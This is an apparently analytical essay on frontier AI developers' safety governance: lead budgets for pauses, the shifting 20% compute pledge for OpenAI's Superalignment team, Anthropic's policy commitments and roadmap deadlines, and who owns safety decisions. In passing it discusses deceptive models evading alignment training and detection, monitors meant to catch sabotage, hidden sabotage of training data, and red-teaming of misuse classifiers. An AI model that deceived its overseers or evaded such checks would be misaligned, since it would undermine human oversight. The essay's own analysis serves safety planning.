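A hypothetical developer, like the company in the rewritten promise, is six months ahead and willing to use half its lead. It is considering three projects. Outside experts would take one month to audit its newest model for hidden aims. Engineers would then need two more months to retrain the model and remove any faults the audit found. A security upgrade would take nine months.

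| Work | Six-month lead, three months to spend | Three-month lead, one and a half months to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, 1 month | Fits | Fits, with about two weeks left |
| Retraining after the audit, 2 months | Fits exactly | Does not fit |
| Security upgrade, 9 months | Fits only if it began at least 6 months before the pause | Fits only if it began at least 7½ months before the pause |

With the six-month lead, the audit and retraining use the whole budget. If the retraining takes a month longer than expected, the company will have to spend two-thirds of its lead or start using a model it has only partly repaired.

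With half the lead, the audit still fits but the retraining does not. That makes the audit much less useful, because the company might learn that its model has hidden aims and have no time to do anything about them. It could spend its entire three-month lead and finish both jobs just as its rival caught up, or it could skip the retraining and restrict the faulty model to work that people can check. If the leaders wait until the audit finds something before they choose, they will decide when they are under the most pressure to carry on.

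The security upgrade takes longer than the whole lead in both cases, so the company can't complete it during a delay. It has to commit money and engineers to the upgrade earlier, while the models are still relatively harmless. How early depends on the arrival date. A company that expects to pause in January 2028, and can pause for at most three months, must start the upgrade by July 2027.

The lead limits the budget only if the company refuses to fall behind. Plan C describes a drastic alternative called "self immolation", in which the leader stops improving its models, lets a rival overtake it and puts all its resources into safety. It would then offer the results to the new leader, and its sacrifice would show governments that it took the danger seriously. Plan C expresses doubt that any chief executive would agree, and says competitors might fail to use the safety methods properly. But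 a company that rejects this option is still making a choice about its budget, so it can't present the length of its lead as the only thing stopping it from doing more.

### How many things have to go right

An arrival date and a lead time are easy to recognise as assumptions, but a plan usually depends on others that its authors do not list. Dickens looked for them in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, which he considered the best plan from any leading AI company as far as he knew. He wrote most of his criticism soon after the paper appeared and was unsure whether the companies' plans had changed by the time he published it. He found that the plan works only if at least eight conditions hold:

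1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to work out protections.
3. Google or someone else can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests can draw out dangerous abilities where they exist.
5. Google can align the AI it uses for alignment research, or easily notice if that AI is misaligned, or use it safely without aligning it.
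6. Google will devote enough computing power to alignment research instead of something more profitable.
7. AI that is useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten human existence.
8. AI weaker than superintelligence can, in principle, solve alignment.

Dickens credited Google with stating the first condition openly. He argued that the plan fails if any of the eight conditions is false, so the plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each condition is probably true.

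He gave no probabilities, so the figures here are illustrative. If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 95% each, it is about 66%. For Google's whole plan to reach 90%, each condition would need to be almost 99% likely to hold.

The conditions are unlikely to be independent, though. If each is 90% likely, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It would be 90% if all eight conditions always failed together, and 20% if no two ever did, because each would then fail in a different tenth of possible futures.

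The chance that all eight conditions hold is probably above 43%, because gradual progress would help with several of them at once. It would give Google more time to develop protections and more chances to learn which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. For example, if gradual progress is 85% likely and gives each condition a 98% chance of holding, while sudden jumps are 15% likely and give each only a 45% chance, then each condition is still about 90% likely overall, but the chance that all eight hold rises to about 72%.

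Some conditions also have fallbacks. Dickens built three alternatives into the fifth condition and praised this part of the plan. If each alternative had an even chance of working and they were independent, at least one would work 87.5% of the time. But a model that is very good at deception could get through alignment training and avoid detection, so the alternatives could easily fail together. Google also plans to restrict and monitor models in case the training has failed.

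Other conditions can be partly met. If Google gave alignment researchers half the computing power they needed, they would probably make slower progress, but the plan might still succeed if there was time to spare. Dickens's claim that a single failure ruins the whole plan is too strong for conditions like this.

A plan with a low chance of success can still be a good one. Mowshowitz quotes Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A, which was that "too many low probability things have to go right for this to work out". Hobbhahn initially took this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, but then realised that it might just be the best available plan for a very hard problem. A plan with a 43% chance of success is still the best choice if the alternatives have a 20% chance. Dickens says in a footnote that the chance of all the conditions holding together matters more than the number of conditions.

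The list is more useful for deciding what to work on. If the conditions were independent, and Google raised the sixth condition's chance of being met from 50% to 90%, the plan's chance of success would be multiplied by 1.8. Raising another condition from 90% to 95% would multiply it by only about 1.06. The sixth condition is also the one most clearly under Google's control, because the company can decide now how much computing power to reserve.

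### Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors

Few companies have said publicly how their competitors' progress would affect their own caution. Anthropic did in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

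Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of what other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Appendix A of the policy adds commitments for three situations.

In the first case, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. "Highly capable" means crossing the threshold for automated AI R&D. In this case, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The promise ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

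In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic promises to match or exceed how much those competitors reduce risk overall, and to delay until it can. In the third case, a competitor has introduced a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not promise to delay.

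The first two situations do not include a close race against a careless competitor, the case where people most need to know what Anthropic would do. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The first promise implies a safety budget without stating its size. Suppose Anthropic were six months ahead and considered any lead over one month significant. It would then be willing to delay for up to five months, provided its rivals kept up their pace. If "significant" meant more than five months, it would delay for at most one. The policy doesn't define "significant", so readers can't tell how long a delay Anthropic has promised. It also doesn't define "soon" or specify what would count as clear evidence about a rival.

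Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its best judgement. Version 3.0 comes closest to a method for measuring a lead in its rules for Risk Reports. If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must set out what it knows about how its models and protections compare with those of competitors. This duty applies whether or not Anthropic is ahead. The company could decide that it had no significant lead, and so did not have to delay under the first promise, without publishing an estimate of its lead in months.

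### Whether a lead can be known, and whether to publish it

A developer could object that nobody can measure its lead. Rivals keep their newest models secret, and a company might be ahead in programming but behind in other kinds of research. The lead could also shrink if a competitor gets more computing power or steals the leader's work. A wrong estimate can have serious consequences. If the hypothetical developer believes it is six months ahead but is really three months ahead, its three-month pause will use up the whole lead.

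The uncertainty is a good reason to state a range, and a company can plan with a fairly wide one. Suppose the same developer thinks its lead is between two and eight months. If it uses half of that lead, it can delay by one to four months. The one-month audit fits in every case, so the company should schedule it. The audit and retraining together fit only if the lead is at least six months, so the company should look for evidence on whether it is before promising both. The nine-month upgrade doesn't fit anywhere in the range, so it has to start early.

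A company that refuses to estimate its lead over rivals still makes decisions based on an assumption about it. When its leaders say that they would lose their lead if they paused, they are assuming that their rivals are close behind. Writing the assumption down lets others in the company challenge it.

Publishing the figure is harder to defend. If a rival six months behind learns that the leader will pause for three months, it can use the chance to close half the gap as a reason to raise money or push its staff harder. A foreign government that reads about a large American lead might increase its own spending. But competitors can already compare released models, so they may learn little from a rough estimate. Publishing could also ease the competition. Anthropic hopes that commitments like those in Appendix A will help prevent an accidental "race to the bottom" on safety if other developers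 visibly invest in safety too. Both arguments rest on guesses about how rivals would react.

A company can avoid most of the danger by publishing its rule for using its lead and keeping its current estimate of that lead confidential. It could announce that it will spend half its lead on safety once its models can automate research, and share the estimate only with its board and with outside evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. Hobbhahn suggested a similar order for sharing plans, starting with the company's decision-makers and ending with the public. The evaluators should make their own estimate, because the company has a reason to exaggerate its lead to customers and investors. Under a promise like Anthropic's, it also has a reason to understate its lead when a delay would be expensive.

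## Named owners and committed resources

A company that decides to use three months of its lead for safety work still needs someone with the authority to impose the delay, and the staff and computing power to use it. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted from July 2023 to May 2024, had famous leaders and the largest budget any developer had publicly promised for such work, but according to people who knew the team, it never received most of that budget.

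### Tests for an owner and a budget

The owner of a safety task should be a person, or an office if people can look up who currently holds it. If a committee of eight owns the task, each member can reasonably believe that someone else is doing it.

Owners also need the authority to stop work, which the invented company gave its head of alignment. Who she reports to matters too, because her superior can usually overrule her. If that superior is also responsible for launching the model on time, she needs a way to take the dispute to the board. The company should also decide in advance who takes over if an owner leaves, or how soon it must appoint a successor.

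A resource commitment needs a quantity, a baseline, a period and someone who can verify it. The baseline is easy to overlook. Suppose a company classes 400 units of its computing power as research and promises 15% of its research computing to safety. The safety team gets 60 units. If the company later reclassifies half of its research as product development, the team gets 30 units and the company still keeps its promise.

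The commitment should include a schedule for spending over the period, or the company can put off most of it until the end. The verifier has to see the usage records and should not work for the executives who set the budget. The company also has to define which work counts as safety, which caused trouble in OpenAI's case.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company admitted that it had no way to keep such an AI from going rogue and wrote that one could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, by July 2027, and would count the problem as solved only if their evidence convinced other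 researchers in machine learning and safety.

The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. The compute budget was therefore central to the method. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

This promise was unusually concrete for an AI company, with named leaders, a deadline, a quantity, a baseline and a period. But OpenAI did not set a schedule, appoint anyone to check that it kept the promise, or disclose how much computing power it had secured. It was also unclear who would receive the 20%. In the announcement, OpenAI first introduced the new team and dedicated the computing power to "this effort", but later dedicated the same 20% to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected many teams to contribute.

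### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got close to 20%, according to about six people familiar with its work. The team had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When researchers asked for more between those reviews, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and the sources said that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

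Sutskever and Leike therefore owned the task but did not control the resources they needed for it. They had to persuade other executives, and Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023, when he voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse, because nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

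The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. The company then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes) reported the company's explanation that it was merging them into its wider research arm. Later that month, OpenAI announced a new safety board, which *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described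 as following the dismantling of the old one.

Cofounder John Schulman took over the scientific leadership of alignment work, but Fortune (2024) listed him among at least eight more researchers who had left by late August. The four-year goal had lost both its original owners and their successor in a little over a year.

### How the promise changed

That summer, five American senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources for AI safety research but omitted the baseline, which was the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was keeping its promise over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that the pledge had always covered safety work across the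 company. The next day Altman restated the pledge in a post reproduced by NDTV.

| Version | 20% of what | For what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Computing power secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Computing power OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety across the company | Not stated |

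In 2023 OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. If the 20% covers all safety work, those efforts can count towards it, which makes the promise much easier to keep, and the company might need to add very little.

Altman's wording seems to make the promise more generous in another way, because 20% of all OpenAI's current computing power would be far more than 20% of what it had in 2023. But he introduced it as something the company had already said, so he may just have been summarising loosely.

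Neither statement contradicts what Kahn's sources said the team received. OpenAI disputed who was entitled to the computing power, and it did not publish how much had gone to safety in total. The reporting therefore makes it very likely that the team got far less than the announcement led people to expect, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke the promise as the company now interprets it. The four years do not end until July 2027.

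### Why 20% of a past stock shrinks

As the company buys more chips, a fixed amount of computing power becomes a smaller share of its total. If total computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, 20% of the original total makes up 20% ÷ *gᵗ* of the total after *t* years.

The decline depends on how the company spreads the computing power over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or a small amount at first and most of it in the last year. The table applies these readings to an imaginary company that has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles its total every year. For the third reading, the table assumes the company gives the team 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth.

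| Year | Total units | Share of total if the team gets 20 units a year | If it gets 5 units a year | If most of it comes in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A true 20% share would come to 300 units over the four years. The most generous of the three readings provides 80 units and the other two provide 20, so the same sentence can describe budgets that differ fourfold, all much smaller than "20%" suggests. The Superalignment team lasted about ten months, and on the delayed reading, a company could have given it 1% for that whole time and still claimed to be on schedule.

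The word "secured" is also ambiguous. Some readers in 2023 took it to include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. On that reading, the baseline would be larger and the share would start to shrink later.

With a fixed amount, a company can promise chips it already has without guessing its future income, and the team knows what it will get. But this team wanted to align future models, which developers would train with ever more computing power, and experiments on larger models generally need more of it too. A safer promise would be 20% of the computing power the company has each quarter, and never less than the team received in the first quarter.

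### Who decides at each developer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the broadest written authority of any single safety office at the three leading developers. Under the July 2026 version of the company's policy, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and oversees the allocation of "sufficient resources" to carry it out. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what the company does next. Anthropic does not specify what happens if they disagree, to whom the officer reports, or how quickly the company must fill a vacancy in the role.

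The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of these decisions afterwards, except in the marginal-risk cases that need their approval. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. These powers help the Trust discover a bad decision, but they do not let it block most decisions under this policy.

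Staff can report violations anonymously, and a report about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The firm could confirm that someone had overseen the allocation of resources, but without a figure for "sufficient" it would be hard to show that the allocation was too small.

Anthropic's policy does not name the officer, but the company announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, its cofounder and chief science officer, was taking over the role from Sam McCandlish, another cofounder. As a cofounder, Kaplan is harder to ignore than a junior manager, but his job as chief science officer also gives him a strong interest in building better models.

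Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects the recommendations, so the advisory group cannot stop a release that the leadership wants. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In 2026 the company wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its section on responsibility assigns compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited. Regulators need this information to know which company to hold responsible, but employees who want to stop a dangerous test need to know whom to call.

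Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an early warning level, bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council approve the response. The framework doesn't specify which council makes the final decision. Google said in April 2025 that DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council.

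| Developer | Who decides | Who can overrule or block the decision | Person named in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | No |
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board | No |
| Google DeepMind | One or more of three councils | Not specified | No |

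Naming an office instead of a person is reasonable in a policy meant to last for years, as long as the office also lasts. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses its models for catastrophic risks, shows how easily that condition can fail. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023. OpenAI reassigned him the following year, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. After his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, also moved on, the company described the work as spread across several teams. Dylan Scandinaro took charge in February 2026 and held the job for about five months.

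In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this, but told TNW that separate research leaders now covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). They all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, whom OpenAI had not previously named as responsible for this work. The *Frontier Governance Framework* still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it, but it was unclear who, if anyone, held that title.

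Splitting up the work might make OpenAI safer. As TNW points out, experts who sit with the engineers can notice problems sooner, and other people may ignore warnings from a central team. But someone still has to judge the dangers together, since people reading separate reports on hacking and deception might underestimate the danger of a model that is good at both. After the change, that person was presumably Jain. OpenAI was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and could use the new version to state her powers and arrange for a successor.

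### What developers have committed since 2025

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This is a real sacrifice, because those engineers could otherwise have built products to sell. But the figure combines three kinds of work. Security work can prevent the theft of a model, while reliability work usually means keeping a service running, which customers would demand anyway. The value of the move also depends on how long the engineers stay and whether Anthropic hires others to replace them in the product teams. Moving 150 engineers out of a group of 300 would be a far bigger change in priorities than moving them out of a group of 3,000.

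Anthropic has also promised to commit resources to ambitious security research under its safety roadmap, but its policy gives no amount. OpenAI's 2026 document is similarly vague about money and staff. In the security section, OpenAI promises to use a "risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively", which is compatible with almost any budget.

Developers have sometimes accepted delays for the sake of safety. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, and restarted it later that month. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) suggested that containing such models might now also require substantial computing resources. OpenAI decided on the pause after its models had caused trouble, so nobody could have relied on it beforehand.

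None of the three developers' frameworks sets aside an ongoing share of money, staff or computing power for safety. Altman's 2024 post comes closest to such a commitment, if he meant 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. That would be a larger promise than the original pledge, with no stated end date and no way for outsiders to check it.

### Whether quotas reward spending

A developer could object that a quota measures the wrong thing. A safety team that must use 20% of the company's chips may run wasteful experiments to avoid losing its allowance, while a study of how a model deceives its testers could need few chips and be worth more than all of them. Managers can also meet a quota by relabelling existing work, which is a realistic worry given OpenAI's wider definition of what its 20% covered.

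The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, set a quota of 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort that likely attackers would make, because it had found that specific methods could become outdated. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. These techniques are well known, so a lack of computing power was probably not the problem, and a bigger quota might not have solved it.

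The newer requirement is closer to what Anthropic wants, but it is harder to check. An auditor can tell from usage records whether a company spent 1%. To decide whether testers tried as hard as a determined attacker, the auditor has to guess what the attacker would do.

Safety research is also slow to produce results. Sutskever and Leike had four years to solve their problem, so ten months was too soon to fairly call them failures. But the team could see within months that it was short of computing power. If an outside auditor had published the team's share of computing power every quarter, OpenAI would have had to explain the shortfall while the team still existed.

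A company can limit the waste by treating the quota as a minimum reserve. The hypothetical developer that promised its head of alignment 15% of its research computing power could let her lend unused capacity to other teams and take it back at a week's notice. She would have no reason to run pointless experiments, and the other teams could not keep the capacity just because a product launch was late. The developer could still use her target of catching 95% of sabotage to judge whether she had used her share well.

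## Dated milestones

The invented company's head of alignment has until 30 June 2027 to build monitors that pass an outside test. The company expects its models to be able to do most of its research by the end of 2028, 18 months after that deadline. If those models arrive in March 2027 instead, monitors finished on the deadline would be three months too late.

The company could instead have told her to finish before its models could do most of its research. That deadline would depend on when the danger arrives, but she would not know how long she had.

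Anthropic uses both kinds of deadline in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it started in February 2026. The company publicly logs its changes to the list, so outsiders can see which dates it kept.

### How calendar and capability deadlines fail

| Deadline | If AI progresses faster than expected | If AI progresses more slowly than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | The company can finish on time but after the danger has arrived | The company does the work early, perhaps on models too weak to test it properly |
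| Capability, such as "before automated AI R&D" | The company has less time than it planned, and slow projects may not fit | The company can keep putting the work off |

Anyone can tell when a date has passed, so a missed deadline is hard to hide. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days later than the three-month interval its policy allowed. It said the extra days had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush.

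That was a sensible reason, because a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. But as AI progress speeds up, models improve more between tests held at a fixed interval. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, models improve threefold in six months and ninefold in a year. At double that speed, they would improve ninefold between six-monthly tests.

A capability deadline avoids this problem, but someone has to decide when models have reached the capability. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful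 models are available before they end.

The company that decides whether a threshold has been reached also has an interest in the answer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

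A developer can combine the two kinds of deadline by telling a team to finish by 30 June 2027 or before models can do most of the company's research, whichever comes first. The date stops the team from putting the work off, and the capability condition covers unexpectedly fast AI progress. Neither speeds up the work itself, so the company needs to estimate the earliest plausible arrival date of dangerous models as well as the most likely one. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such models will arrive before 30 June 2027, it is accepting the same chance of being late even if its staff finish on that date.

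### The ledger of Anthropic's goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to maintain the roadmap, report whether it meets the roadmap's goals, and set new goals when it does. The goals cover security, alignment, policy and safeguards against misuse. Anthropic describes them as ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments.

The table combines the update log of Anthropic's roadmap (2026) with the fuller descriptions of closed goals in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). "Red-teaming" means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses.

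| Goal | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Set a follow-up goal on customer data, or announce that there will be none | 11 May 2026 | Anthropic announced on 5 May that there would be none |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted it as met on 8 July |
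| List what a highly secure research environment needs, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", according to Anthropic |
| Build a prototype that traces a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Met, according to Anthropic |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (the main alignment goal) | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with no dated successor |
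| Find ways around Anthropic's own safeguards as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Propose a policy on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Open, added on 19 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
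| Propose a policy on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Open, added on 19 October |
| Make a strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added on 19 October |

Anthropic had added no later entries by 24 November. On 30 November its chief executive outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would include evaluators inside AI companies and limits on the pace of development, which are the subjects of the two open policy goals. In October the company promised to explain how to fund the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. If Anthropic counts the essay towards the December goal, readers can check whether it covers all three.

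### What Anthropic counted as completed

Anthropic counted six of the eight closed items as met, but the items varied widely in difficulty. It had been highly confident of meeting the first two, which only required choosing some projects and writing a report.

The red-teaming goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it. The company uses classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological or chemical weapons, and pays outsiders to find ways around them. It wanted an internal method that matched all of them combined. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human entries on eight questions, each against three generations of classifier. The system won 23 of the 24 contests and drew one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had needed weeks or months.

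This impressive result came about 12 weeks ahead of schedule, but the comparison was somewhat narrower than the goal. It covered only biological weapons, and the system had to beat the best single entry each time. The comparison did not measure the variety of weaknesses found, which may be wider when many people work separately. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial overall and planned to publish the details later.

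Calling a milestone "completed" can leave out a lot, as with the secure research environment. This project was a small trial of how Anthropic would work if it isolated its networks and put its main systems under extreme security. In April, the company set a 15 May deadline for listing the components it would need and making a first estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed the work to 30 September because it wanted the staff for its broader security goal and, after early discussions, doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

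By October, Anthropic had gone beyond a list and built prototypes to measure how much extreme security would slow its staff. But it had not focused on physical security, which the trial was supposed to include. Anthropic marked the goal "Completed" in its archive of old goals and acknowledged the gap in the update below.

The second security project was meant to detect attackers who secretly alter a model after training. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. In the process, it added digital signatures to all of its internal model traffic, which have already revealed one harmless fault. The company renamed the method from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it now thinks a strict proof is only one of several ways to get high assurance.

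The customer-data goal produced a report but no further public date. Anthropic promises some customers not to keep their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. The company wrote in the goal's summary that it would set new goals based on the report, but the details allowed it to announce that it would not. It chose not to set new goals, saying that a major project on data retention was under way and that internal processes would keep it moving. The work may well have continued at full speed, but outsiders no longer have a date for checking on its progress.

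### The alignment goal with no dated successor

By 1 October 2026, Anthropic aimed to check its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and to assess its models partly by interpretability. It also planned to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by seeing whether its assessors could catch models it had deliberately made misaligned.

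Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date. It had kept the public document up to date and had included evidence from interpretability in all its recent system cards, its reports on new models. It had also run tests with misaligned models, but said it had done so "not as extensively" as it had intended. Anthropic did not say whether it had met the goal. Judged by the original wording, it met part of the goal but fell short on the thorough testing.

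Anthropic had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a recent repeat found nothing either. Stopping it would save effort, but the lack of findings is weak evidence that the check is useless, because even a good check will usually find nothing if sabotage of training data is rare. The goal also covered only serious conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a model that hid its sabotage from Claude would pass.

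Anthropic had already changed one deadline within this goal. Until July it planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. It then specified that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new version. The company called this a clarification, but it allows a longer wait. If Anthropic changed the document on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 May, the public update would be due by 30 July instead of 1 April.

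Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without its own dated goal. The planned records of AI development should help with alignment, because Anthropic wants to search them for concerning behaviour by its models as well as its staff. The company still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate research, so the deadline for them is now, in effect, a level of AI capability rather than a date.

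It can be reasonable to take time before setting another date. Alignment research is unpredictable, and a team that must show results by October may choose tests it can finish by then over more important ones. Anthropic said it wanted to think about which goals work best for alignment, but did not say when it would finish doing so. It had given itself six weeks for a follow-up on customer data, which is a much less important question.

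### Automated research in early 2027, better security in July

Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its AI could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI itself. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but its broadest security goal, hardening its systems against theft and tampering, is not due until 1 July 2027. If "early 2027" means January to March, that deadline falls three to six months after the point by which Anthropic thinks its AI could have this capability.

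The company's list of what it expects to have done by the time of automated research includes the two security projects, the red-teaming, the automated investigations and the central records, but not the broad security goal.

In Anthropic's defence, "plausible as soon as" describes the early end of a range, and the most likely date may be well after July. The goal also consists of many small improvements, each useful as soon as it is in place, and the company might have made most of them by March. But Anthropic itself argues that security depends on the weakest link, and an attacker may need only one remaining gap.

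The gap between the two dates has not narrowed. In the May version of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) gave the same forecast and the same July deadline. By October it had made the goal more ambitious by adding the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, but it had kept the deadline. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up makes the early end of the forecast harder to dismiss.

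A company can also delay its models when its safety work is behind schedule. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

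The delay improves the order of events. Under the old schedule, training would have started before the automated investigations and central records were due on 1 January. Now it will start around or after that date. It could still begin more than five months before the broad security deadline, and the delay does not stop Anthropic from using its existing models to speed up research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. This gives staff some time to examine a new model, but it covers only a small part of a gap of several months.

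### OpenAI's dates for automated researchers

OpenAI has set target dates for its AI capabilities: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled person a few days. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements.

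These dates help with safety planning because staff can count back from them. If an automated researcher is due in March 2028, a nine-month security upgrade to protect it has to start by June 2027. The disbanded Superalignment team's deadline of July 2027 would have fitted this schedule well, because it fell eight months before the researcher is due.

If a company sets dates for its research goals but not for its safety goals, the research goals can take priority. A manager who wants more computing power for the automated researcher can argue that a shortage might cause the company to miss its March 2028 target, while a safety team with no deadline has a harder time showing what a shortage would delay.

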